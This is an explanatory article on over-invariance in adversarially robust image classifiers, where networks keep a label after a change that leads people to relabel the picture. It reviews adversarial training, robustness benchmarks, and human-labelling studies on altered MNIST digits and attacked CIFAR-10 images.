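# Over-invariance in adversarially robust classifiers and its mismatch with human perception

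## What is over-invariance, and why does a fixed perturbation size invite it?

An image classifier is over-invariant when it keeps its prediction even though the picture has changed so much that people would give it a different label. For example, a network is over-invariant on a handwritten 3 if it labels the digit correctly but still outputs 3 after someone has redrawn it as a 5. Papers also call this fault "excessive invariance" or "under-sensitivity".

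Research on over-invariance grew out of work on the opposite fault, oversensitivity to small changes. Neural networks that classify photographs accurately will often switch to a wrong label when an attacker makes a carefully chosen change too faint for anyone to see. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, shows the network such altered pictures during training and teaches it to keep its label. Because people also keep their label under faint noise, many researchers came to think that adversarially trained networks see more as people do. That is still in dispute. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared four leading robust networks with human viewers and found the networks' category boundaries markedly misaligned with people's. Over-invariance is one way the networks can differ from people, and it arises partly from using one fixed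 perturbation size for every picture.

### Pictures as points in space

A classifier is a function f that assigns one of C labels to a picture x. The picture is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. A neural network turns the list into C scores, called logits, converts them into probabilities and outputs the label with the highest probability. This divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is where regions with different labels meet, and a picture's margin is its distance from that boundary.

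To call a change "small" one needs a measure of size, and the usual choice is an l-p norm. If δ is the list of changes to the picture's values, then

‖δ‖p = (|δ1|^p + |δ2|^p + …)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the lp norm is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest single change dominates the sum, and the l-infinity norm is the size of that change. An l-infinity limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Researchers also speak of an l0 norm, which counts how many pixels have changed.

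The epsilon ball around x is the set of images within distance ε of x under the chosen norm. It usually serves as the threat model, which specifies the perturbations the classifier should withstand. The l-p norms do not depend on where in the image a change falls or what it depicts. Shuffling the entries of a perturbation δ leaves all its l-p norms unchanged, even though it can turn a drawn object into meaningless specks.

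### Training against the worst picture in the ball

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make a loss L small on average, where the loss is large when the network gives little probability to the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form by putting the worst picture in the ball in place of the original:

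min over θ of the average over (x, y) of ( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the perturbation of size at most ε that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. The label y stays fixed throughout, so the network is trained to give x + δ the label of the original x, whatever x + δ shows.

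Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which for the l-infinity norm runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point inside the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. Its sign shows, for each value, whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.
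3. Move every value by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project back into the ball: wherever a value has moved more than ε from the original, reset it to the limit.
5. Repeat from the gradient computation for a set number of rounds, then train the network on the result under the original label.

For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, they used seven attack steps of size 2 within a ball of radius 8, on a 0-to-255 brightness scale. The network they trained correctly classified 87.3% of the original test pictures, and 45.8% after a 20-step version of the attack altered them.

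Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, described adversarial training as a way to keep a network from relying on non-robust features. These are quantities computed from an image that predict its label only until an adversary perturbs the image. A robust feature still predicts the label after the worst perturbation the threat model allows.

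### What a robustness score measures

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the threat model. Computing it exactly is infeasible for all but small networks, so researchers attack the network and count the pictures it still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound, because an attack can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists. Weak attacks therefore overestimate robust accuracy, and many published defences looked strong until researchers tested them with better attacks.

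Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the trouble to PGD itself. PGD uses a fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others. The usual loss is also fragile, because multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant changes none of its decisions but can shrink the gradient to zero in computer arithmetic, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses, one searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, and one uses only the network's outputs, without gradients. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In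 all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the field's main public leaderboard, evaluates models with AutoAttack and fixes the perturbation radius for all entries. The radius is 8/255 in l-infinity or 0.5 in l2 on CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in l-infinity on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 adversarially trained networks across four of the leaderboard's tracks. The 98 on the CIFAR-10 l-infinity track average 53.4% robust accuracy. The best of them reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on unperturbed images, a large improvement since 2017.

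All of these scores rest on the assumption that people would give every picture in the ball the same label. Croce and colleagues took their radii from earlier work, which had picked them "such that the true label should stay the same" for every normal picture in the ball. Mądry and colleagues likewise wanted the perturbation set to capture perceptual similarity, and they named better notions of similarity as a direction for research. But no step of AutoAttack checks the assumption. If a picture in the ball shows a different object, a network gains robust accuracy by keeping the old label there and loses it by switching to the new one. In an extreme case that Mądry and colleagues mentioned in passing, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can label the grey image correctly for every original picture.

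### Two kinds of adversarial example

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) base their definitions on human labels. They posit an oracle O that gives the true label for any input, which in practice is the label human viewers agree on. The oracle gives each input either one of the C class labels or a garbage label, ⊥, for pictures that people cannot place in any class. A good classifier f has f(x) = O(x) whenever O(x) is a class label, even if the picture is odd or artificial.

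In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input an attacker builds so that f and O disagree. Two narrower kinds each involve a natural image x that f classifies correctly and an altered version x′.

| | Sensitivity adversarial example | Invariance adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Changes: f(x′) ≠ f(x) | Stays: f(x′) = f(x) |
| Human label | Assumed to stay: O(x′) = O(x) | Changes to another real class: O(x′) ≠ O(x) and O(x′) ≠ ⊥ |
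| Size of the change | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε |

The table uses the word "assumed" because the definition of a sensitivity adversarial example requires only a changed prediction and a perturbation within the size limit. It doesn't require people's label to stay the same, which is an assumption about ε. If that assumption holds, invariance adversarial examples can exist only outside the ball, so the two faults occur in separate regions. Otherwise, a classifier can have perfect robust accuracy at radius ε and still be wrong, by human judgment, inside the ball.

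The size limit for invariance adversarial examples was a deliberate addition. A year earlier, the same five researchers had set no limit in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2019). Without a limit, the attack is trivial if only the final prediction matters. To "attack" a picture of an 8, one can present any unaltered digit of another class that the classifier mistakes for an 8, which amounts to finding an ordinary error.

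Toy cases in the 2019 paper show that a classifier can have one of the two faults without the other. A classifier that outputs the same label for every input has no sensitivity adversarial examples, since nothing changes its prediction, but it is as over-invariant as a classifier can be. It still scores poorly on robust accuracy, because it gets most test pictures wrong even without a perturbation. Jacobsen and colleagues concluded that the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness involves at least three terms: accuracy, sensitivity and invariance.

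Their other case involves a classifier that is nearly perfect on test data. The task is to tell whether a point in 500-dimensional space lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier computes the point's distance from the centre but leaves out 10 of the 500 coordinates. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere, shifting its length into the missing coordinates, until the computed distance is short enough to flip the prediction, even though the true class is unchanged. The attacker can also take a point on the inner sphere and add length only in the missing coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. This changes the true class but not the prediction. Both errors come from the missing coordinates, but a test for sensitivity alone, run on the inner sphere, would detect neither.

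### A norm that disagrees with people

The central argument of Tramèr and colleagues needs one more quantity. The label-change distance of a picture x with label y is the size of the smallest perturbation that gives it a different human label:

ε*(x) = min ‖Δ‖ such that O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥

It depends on the picture, the norm and the viewers. No network enters into it.

A distance measure is aligned with the oracle if, for every picture, all pictures with the same label are nearer than any picture with a different label. A single exception makes the measure misaligned. Under a misaligned measure, then, some picture has a change that keeps its label and is at least as large as another change that alters it.

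For a photograph x of a cat, the nearest picture that people label differently might lie at distance 0.3, so ε*(x) = 0.3. Another picture at distance 0.5 might still plainly show the cat, perhaps in brighter light.

With a training radius of 0.2, the ball contains neither the brighter cat at 0.5 nor the picture at 0.3, so the training objective sets no target for either. The network may label the brighter cat "dog" without any penalty, which would be a sensitivity error on a change that no person would care about. At a radius of 0.4, the ball includes the picture at 0.3. The training target for that picture is "cat", although people see something else in it. If training succeeds, the network gives it the wrong label, and the picture is an invariance adversarial example. The brighter cat is still outside the ball. The radius must reach 0.5 to cover it, but every ball that large also contains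 the picture at 0.3, so no radius guarantees the right label on both.

Training with too small a radius allows the network to err at 0.5, whereas training with too large a radius forces it to err at 0.3. A network trained at 0.2 might still classify both pictures correctly because of other things it has learned about cats. The argument therefore limits what the training objective can guarantee, but it does not show that every robust network is over-invariant. One cautious option is to keep the radius below the label-change distance of every picture and accept some sensitivity beyond it. Whether the radii in use are that small has to be measured. For handwritten digits, some are too large, since Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within the radii of several robust networks so that people read them as a different number.

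Two altered versions of an ImageNet photograph show how poorly the l2 norm can track what people see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in the photograph with a pineapple, a change of l2 size 19. They also added random noise of the same size to the original, and the result still clearly shows a goldfinch. In a similar pair, a change of size 22 replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry. A classifier robust to l2 changes of size 19 would have to label the pineapple a goldfinch, but one robust only to smaller changes would not be guaranteed to label the noisy goldfinch correctly.

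Some arithmetic makes the equality less surprising. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has about 150,000 values. Noise of l2 size 19, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.05. A change of the same size confined to a patch of 37 by 37 pixels can move every value there by about 0.3, and a patch that size can hold a small bird. This is why Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem in any dataset that contains small objects, where a modest l2 change can cover the object that determines the label. The photographs illustrate the geometry and are not examples of a real network failing. As Tramèr and colleagues pointed out, nobody in 2020 could train ImageNet classifiers to withstand more than negligible perturbations.

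### Why a better distance is hard to come by

Tramèr and colleagues proved, in their Lemma 4, that constructing a distance that fully agrees with human perception is as hard as constructing a classifier that matches the oracle on every input. This makes it hard to avoid over-invariance by replacing the l-p norm with such a distance.

The proof constructs a perfect classifier from an aligned distance, and an aligned distance from a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance, the classifier needs only one labelled picture per class, such as one cat, one dog and one lorry. It gives each new picture the label of the nearest example. This label is always right, because alignment means that every picture with the right label is nearer than every picture with a wrong one. Anyone who had an aligned distance would therefore not need to train a network with it. Conversely, given a perfect classifier,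 we can define an aligned distance that is 0 between two pictures if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not.

The lemma is about perfect alignment across the entire space of pictures, which requires every photograph of a cat to be nearer to every other photograph of a cat than to any photograph of a dog. Adversarial training needs only a region around each training picture that includes as many harmless changes as possible but none that alter the label. The lemma does not rule out a measure that defines such regions better than an l-p norm does. Croce and colleagues list several candidates that researchers have tried, including small shifts and rotations, changes of colour, and distances in another network's internal representation.

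A more modest repair would keep the norm and vary the radius. Standard adversarial training applies the same ε to every picture, although the change needed to alter the true label varies: a few strokes turn a 1 into a 7, while other digits need more redrawing. There is some evidence that robustness does not require a uniform ε. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and identified the pictures that an attack could make the network misclassify with a tenth of the usual perturbation. Cutting the training perturbation for those pictures to a tenth, or to zero, hardly affected the network's final robustness, and a suitable reduced setting improved accuracy on unperturbed pictures. Cutting it for the remaining pictures badly damaged robustness. This result bears on over-invariance only indirectly, because they chose the pictures for their closeness to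 the network's decision boundary, and those need not be the ones that people would relabel after a small change.

### Three places where a prediction can outlast its object

Writers use "excessive invariance" for faults in different regions of image space, sometimes within one paragraph. In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) report that adversarial training can reshape a classifier far outside the perturbation ball and that adversarially trained networks tend to be more invariant than ordinary ones. They then illustrate the danger with the goldfinch and the pineapple, which concern the inside of the ball. They also caution that networks robust to l-p perturbations still seem more human-aligned than non-robust ones. Evidence about one region does not automatically apply to another, so it helps to distinguish them.

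Inside the training ball, a network is over-invariant when ε is larger than the label-change distance and the network keeps its original label on inputs between the two distances. The misalignment argument applies only to this case. Training rewards the network for keeping a label that is wrong for those inputs, so a network that meets its objective more fully is wrong more often, and a proof of robustness at radius ε would prove that the network makes this error. Reducing ε below the label-change distance removes the cause.

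The training objective sets no target beyond the training radius, but a network may still keep its label past the point where people change theirs. Tramèr and colleagues found this in digit classifiers trained at an l-infinity radius of 0.2. When digits were redrawn, within a limit of 0.3 or more, so that people read a new number, these classifiers kept the old label more often than an undefended network did. Yet a PGD attack of size 0.3 reduced the accuracy of a network trained at 0.2 to 6%. Evidently, a classifier can change its label too easily in one direction and fail to change it in another, at the same distance from the same picture. Some researchers treat the problem as one of excessive margins. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes a method based on this view, helper-based training (HAT), which adds training examples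 at twice the adversarial perturbation to stop the decision boundary from moving too far out.

The region where a network's prediction stays constant can extend far beyond any training ball. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) reverses the usual constraint by requiring the change to be larger than a set size while the prediction stays the same. The resulting pictures look like coloured noise, yet the network keeps its original label with near-total confidence. They fall outside the definition that Tramèr and colleagues gave, because people would put them in no class at all. Their oracle label is therefore ⊥, and there is no new label that the network has missed. Borji also obtained these pictures from ordinary networks with no adversarial training, where a smaller training radius could not fix the problem.

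## Do robust digit classifiers keep a label after people have changed theirs?

Adversarial training rewards a network for over-invariance whenever the training radius is larger than the label-change distance. The main test of whether trained networks behave this way uses handwritten digits. Jacobsen and colleagues first ran it in 2019. Tramèr and colleagues, the same five researchers, extended it a year later with larger changes, hand-edited pictures and a network with a proof of robustness. In both papers they altered digits slightly, asked people to read the results, and checked whether the networks' answers changed when people's did.

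### Why handwritten digits

The digits come from MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test pictures, all greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. Jacobsen and colleagues conceded that MNIST is usually a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, because nearly every pixel is either black or white and the ten classes lie far apart. But a test for over-invariance inside the ball needs networks that are robust over a ball large enough to contain a different object. The usual l-infinity radius is 0.3 on MNIST, almost a third of the brightness scale, but only 8/255, or about 0.03, on CIFAR-10. MNIST was also the one dataset on which many researchers thought robustness was nearly solved, so if l-p robustness led to human-like answers on any dataset, it should have done so on MNIST.

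Jacobsen and colleagues cited *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* for the view that MNIST was nearly solved, but in that paper Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had argued that it was "far from being solved". One of their reasons was that a crude trick makes a network much more robust on black-and-white pictures. They rounded every pixel to pure black or pure white before giving the image to an ordinary network. Under l-infinity attacks of size 0.3, this network kept 64% accuracy without adversarial training, compared with 0% for the same kind of network without rounding and 88% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

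Rounding can also cause over-invariance, as Jacobsen and colleagues showed in a simple warm-up example. MNIST digits are white on black. Suppose someone adds strokes to a 1 at a brightness of 0.49, so that people read a grey-and-white 4. Rounding at 0.5, which protects the classifier from faint noise, turns the new strokes back to black and makes the altered picture identical to the original 1. Any network that receives the rounded image must then give both pictures the same label.

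### Turning one digit into another

To alter digits automatically, the researchers needed changes that were small under a chosen norm but large enough to give people a new digit. For the l0 norm, which counts changed pixels, the method runs as follows:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and gather all training pictures of other digits, leaving out the least typical fifth.
2. Rotate each of these by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, shear it by up to 20% and resize it by up to 50%. Keep the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. It might be a 3, now aligned with the 8.
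3. Mark every pixel whose brightness differs by more than 0.5 between the two pictures.
4. Group the marked pixels into clusters with a standard algorithm, spectral clustering. Each cluster is roughly one stroke or piece of a stroke.
5. Apply every possible subset of the clusters to the original 8. Three clusters give eight candidates.
6. Score each candidate with a generative network that estimates how likely the picture is as an example of the new digit, and use the scores to pick out a small change that still works.

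The last three steps remove changes that don't affect which digit a person sees. In Jacobsen and colleagues' worked example, only one cluster of changed pixels was needed to turn the 8 into a 3. The others made the result look more like the particular 3 from the training set. Selecting clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average, and the final images differ from the originals in about 25 of 784 pixels.

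The l-infinity version is simpler because the limit applies to each pixel separately. The researchers chose target digits they had found convincing, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, aligned a training example as before, and moved every pixel towards it as far as the limit allowed. The limit was 0.3 in 2019, and Tramèr and colleagues added a limit of 0.4.

Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 halves the smallest difference in brightness an attacker can leave between an old stroke and a new one. At a limit of 0.3, an attacker can draw a new stroke at brightness 0.3 and fade an old one from 1 to 0.7, so the old stroke is still brighter by 0.4. At a limit of 0.4, the new stroke can reach 0.4 and the old one can fade to 0.6, a difference of 0.2.

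Tramèr and colleagues also edited digits by hand. One of them changed each digit in whatever way seemed to turn it into another, using a pixel editor that enforced the limit.

None of these methods uses a classifier, so the researchers could show the same pictures to every network, and no picture was chosen because it fooled a particular one. However, the pictures are not the worst case for any network. An attack designed around one network's weaknesses might find more failures.

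### What people read in the altered digits

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered and half drawn at random from the altered ones. Of the 100 unaltered digits, 98 got the right label from everyone who saw them, and the other two got it from more than 90%. People gave new labels to the altered digits at the following rates.

| Method | Size of the change | Share of pictures that people relabelled |
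|---|---|---|
| Automated, l0 | about 25 pixels | 55% |
| Automated, l-infinity | 0.3 | 21% |
| Automated, l-infinity | 0.4 | 37% |
| Edited by hand, l-infinity | 0.4 | 88% |

Under the stated rule, a picture counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave it the same new label. The first two rates, 55% for the l0 pictures and 21% for the l-infinity pictures at 0.3, do not quite fit that rule. Both appear in a table by Jacobsen and colleagues, and Tramèr and colleagues kept them. In their text, however, Jacobsen and colleagues report that 48 of the 100 l0 pictures and 14 of the l-infinity pictures passed. They also report that 34 of the l0 pictures kept their old label by the same standard and that people reached no consensus on 18, so a count of 55 would bring the total to 107. The higher figures probably include every picture whose most common answer was a new digit,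 even without a 70% majority, since the researchers used the most common answer when they compared networks.

Each successful edit, automated or manual, gives an upper bound on the label-change distance ε*(x). If people relabel a digit after a change of size 0.4, then ε*(x) for that digit is at most 0.4. A failed edit doesn't show that ε*(x) is above the limit, because a better edit might have worked. At the 0.4 limit, the automated method succeeded 37% of the time and hand editing 88%, so the automated method misses many possible label changes. For most of the hand-edited digits, a ball of radius 0.4 around the original contains a picture of a different digit. Only the automated result is available for a radius of 0.3, and its 21% is a lower bound on the share of digits whose label can change within that distance.

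Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) also found the automatically generated pictures unreliable in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They generated 500 pictures and had ten people label each one. The algorithm assumes that its picture now shows the target digit, but people often disagreed, so the researchers concluded that it does not determine the labels correctly. Such pictures are useful for testing a network only after people have labelled them.

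### Which networks agreed with people

The researchers took the pictures that people had relabelled and checked how often each network gave the new label. For the l-infinity pictures at radius 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, while a network trained with PGD at that radius agreed on 0%. In the 2019 experiment, whenever a network disagreed with people, it gave the digit's original label, so these errors were over-invariance and not general confusion about odd-looking pictures.

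The pictures lie inside the PGD-trained network's training ball, so its errors are the ones that the misalignment argument predicts.

The l0 pictures allow a comparison with four more networks. Two come from Schott and colleagues. Their ABS (analysis by synthesis) network learns a separate generative model for each digit and picks the digit whose model best fits the picture. Binary-ABS also rounds every pixel to black or white. The third network, l0 Sparse, uses a sparse Fourier transform to withstand changes to a few pixels, and the fourth was trained with PGD under an l2 limit. The right-hand column below gives the median number of pixels an attacker had to change to make each network misclassify a digit. These figures come from separate measurements by Schott and colleagues, who used their own undefended network and the public network of Mądry and colleagues.

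| Network | Agreement with people on relabelled l0 pictures | Pixels needed to cause an error |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 9 |
| ABS | 58% | 22 |
| PGD, l-infinity | 56% | 4 |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 36 |
| l0 Sparse | 38% | not measured |
| PGD, l2 | 27% | not measured |

Every defended network matched people's labels less often than the undefended one did. Among the undefended network, ABS and Binary-ABS, agreement also fell as robustness to pixel changes rose, which is the trade-off Tramèr and colleagues set out to show.

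The network trained with an l-infinity limit does not fit that ordering. An attacker needs to change only four pixels to fool it, fewer than for the undefended network, yet it missed almost half of the new digits. Its training never covered such changes, because an l0 change can take a pixel from black to white. The network trained with an l2 limit is a similar exception, agreeing with people on just 5% of the l-infinity pictures although l-infinity attacks cut its accuracy to 1%. So a network trained in one norm can be over-invariant to changes measured in another, even when it has almost no robustness in that second norm. The sensitivity to real changes that a network loses does not always match the robustness it gains.

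### A valid proof of the wrong answer

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified defences instead prove that no picture within a set distance of the original changes the prediction. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained an MNIST network with this guarantee for about 87% of the test digits at an l-infinity radius of 0.4.

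The basic technique is interval bound propagation. Each pixel of a picture x may take any value within 0.4 of its original value, so it starts as an interval instead of a number. A layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum. From the intervals going in, one can compute the lowest and highest values that could come out. Repeating this layer by layer gives bounds on the final scores. If the score for the correct digit y stays above the score for every other digit even in the worst case, then

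f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.4

The bounds are loose because the calculation assumes each unit in a layer can reach its extreme independently of the others. Zhang and colleagues combined these bounds during training with tighter ones computed backwards from the output. This produced weights for which the final check succeeds more often.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the published network on all 100 of their automated pictures at 0.4, including those that people had not relabelled. Its predictions matched the original test labels on 96% of them, an excellent score by the usual measure of robustness. It agreed with people on 63%, according to the paper's results section, or 60%, according to its introduction. The 63% fits the other numbers better, because people had relabelled 37% of these pictures and a network that never changed its answer would therefore score 63%. The network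 agreed with people on 12% of the hand-edited pictures, which is also the expected score for a network that never changed its answer, since people had relabelled 88% of them.

The proof is correct, but it concerns only whether the classifier gives x′ the original digit's label, y, and not what people see in x′. Reading "87% guaranteed accuracy" as a promise of correct answers assumes that y is still the right label throughout the ball. The human study shows that, at a radius of 0.4, y is often no longer the right label.

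The guarantee makes the errors unavoidable. People relabelled 88% of the hand-edited digits. If the guarantee covers 87% of them, as it does of the test set, then at least 75% are both guaranteed and relabelled (87 + 88 − 100). For each of those, the guarantee proves that the network keeps the original label and so gives the wrong answer.

### Past the training radius

If we compare only one robust network with one undefended network, any difference may come from their design rather than their robustness. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used PGD to train a series of networks, raising the l-infinity radius in steps from 0 to 0.4. As the radius increased, robust accuracy rose but agreement with people on the relabelled pictures fell. A second series showed the same pattern for the l0 pictures. They trained those networks with a limit on the l1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes,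 as a practical substitute for l0.

The series also showed that over-invariance persists at larger perturbations than robustness does. Robustness tends to end near the training radius. Mądry and colleagues had already seen a "sharp drop" in accuracy shortly beyond 0.3 for the MNIST network they trained at 0.3. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020), a network trained at 0.3 correctly classified 91% of digits under attacks of size 0.3 but only 15% at size 0.4. Over-invariance continued past the training radius in the networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained at 0.2, which still did worse than an undefended network on digits redrawn with changes of 0.3 or more.

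A classifier's results on attacks and on redrawn digits can differ because an attack can succeed through any one weak direction, whereas a redrawn digit tests only the direction towards another digit. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the extra invariance in that direction to overly-robust features, which predict the label in the dataset but stay the same when an image changes enough for people to label it differently. The finding makes it harder to dismiss over-invariance as the classifier doing exactly what it was trained to do, because the training objective sets no target at the distances of the redrawn digits.

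### Few pictures and a changing baseline

The l-infinity comparison at 0.3 covers only the 21 pictures that people relabelled, so 33% agreement means seven pictures and 0% means none. The two networks differ on those seven pictures, and the same network matches the human label each time. If each difference had been equally likely to favour either network, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 64 tries. That is reasonable evidence that these two networks differ, but it gives little indication of how large the difference is in general. The l0 comparison is more reliable because it covers 55 pictures, of which 80% is 44 and 56% is 31.

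The undefended network's results are a bigger worry because they differ between the two papers. In the 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues reported that this network agreed with people on 54% of the l0 pictures and 0% of the l-infinity pictures. In the 2020 paper the figures are 80% and 33%, while the l0 figures for the other five networks are the same in both. Against the 2019 baseline, adversarial training did no visible harm on the l-infinity pictures, because the undefended network already disagreed with people on all of them, and on the l0 pictures ABS and the l-infinity PGD network did slightly better than the undefended one. How much harm a defence does therefore depends heavily on which undefended network it is compared with.

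Even by the later baseline, the undefended network kept an outdated label on two-thirds of the l-infinity pictures, which means that much of the failure on them can't be due to adversarial training. A likely cause is that the training data is black and white. An ordinary network has hardly ever been trained on dark grey strokes and may ignore them, much as a rounding step would. The series of networks trained at increasing radii is better evidence about the effect of adversarial training, since it doesn't depend on a single choice of baseline.

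Rauter and colleagues ran an independent check using the hand-made pictures that Tramèr and colleagues had published. They trained one network normally and then adversarially, with PGD at 0.3, so the design stayed the same. Agreement with people fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Agreement also fell in the original experiments, but this drop is much milder than a fall to zero, and 57.9% is far above the certified network's 12%. The radius may explain part of the gap. The certified network had a guarantee at 0.4, whereas a network trained at 0.3 has usually lost most of its robustness by then, and an edit of size 0.4 can lie outside its ball. The 57.9% may be an average over several runs, since Rauter and colleagues count 100 test pictures and no whole number out of 100 gives that percentage.

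One objection is that the fault lies with the radius, not with adversarial training. If someone with a pixel editor can turn most digits into other digits within a limit of 0.4, then 0.4 was a bad choice, and a network that keeps its label there has met a badly set target. This is correct for pictures within the radius, and the researchers largely accept it. Jacobsen and colleagues concluded that the radius needs to be chosen more carefully, but they still regarded l-p robustness as a useful benchmark. They added that one radius for the whole dataset may be hard to find, because some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others.

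Tramèr and colleagues can also point to the networks trained at 0.2 in reply. The smaller radius shrinks the region in which training requires wrong answers, but it left those networks vulnerable to attacks just beyond that radius and still more over-invariant than an undefended network.

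## Do the perturbation sizes used on natural images change what people see?

On CIFAR-10, an attack within the standard l-infinity bound of 8/255 can sometimes make people see a different object in a photograph. The best available count suggests that this happens to just under 3% of the test images when the attack targets a highly robust network. The evidence for ImageNet comes from perturbations larger than the 4/255 bound used there. The changes that led people to relabel handwritten digits were roughly ten or more times as large as either bound, so the digit results could not show whether perturbations this small change what people see in natural images.

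### Label changes above the standard bounds

Tramèr and colleagues experimented only on digits, but they also cited earlier signs that perturbations can change what people see in photographs. On ImageNet, Co and colleagues (2018) found that a perturbation of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain print, and cats and shower curtains are both ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues (2018) reliably fooled human labellers with changes of 25/255.

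In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist changes of up to 4/255, then used PGD to attack it with changes eight times as large, about 32/255. Many of the resulting images looked like members of another class. The same attack on an ordinary network produced images that looked like noisy copies of the originals. They judged the images by eye, without a panel of labellers. They also wrote that changes of this size could "truly change the class of the image", which would make it impossible to train against them. Two other groups were nevertheless trying to train CIFAR-10 networks at 32/255, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that those networks were already over-invariant.

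An attack on an ordinary network changes the image in a way that affects the network but means nothing to people. A robust network ignores most such changes, so an attack on it has to alter features that people also use, such as edges or textures. Each of these sizes is therefore only an upper bound on the label-change distance, and a search guided by a more robust network might lower that bound.

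### A predicted ceiling near 90%

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used the most robust CIFAR-10 network of its time and found that perturbations at the standard bound can change the label people give a picture. They wanted to explain why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 71%, when ordinary networks classified nearly all the unaltered pictures correctly. One possible reason was that nobody had trained a large enough network on enough data.

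To test this, they trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million adjustable weights on up to 100 million synthetic pictures from image generators. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the training runs. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. For ideal synthetic pictures, the fit gave E = 0.48. A separate straight-line fit converts loss into robust accuracy:

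accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 ≈ 0.90

So the formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% even with unlimited network size and data. A second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues tried gives E = 0.52, which the same conversion turns into 87%. With pictures from one of their best real generators, the first formula levels off at about 84%. All these figures are extrapolations, since no network had come close to them. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching 90% would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

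They also used the formulas to choose an efficient combination of network size and data. The best resulting network classified 93.68% of unaltered test pictures correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

### What people saw in the pictures that beat the network

The network failed on the remaining 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, including about 630 that it got wrong even without an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether the attacked versions still matched their labels.

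Three members of the research team assigned each of the 2,629 attacked pictures to one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They later did the same for the unaltered versions. They worked at their own pace over several days. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can also process pictures, served as a fourth rater for the attacked versions.

The participants gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked pictures on average, and GPT-4 gave it to 44%. Each participant's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered ones, and the average drop was 25%.

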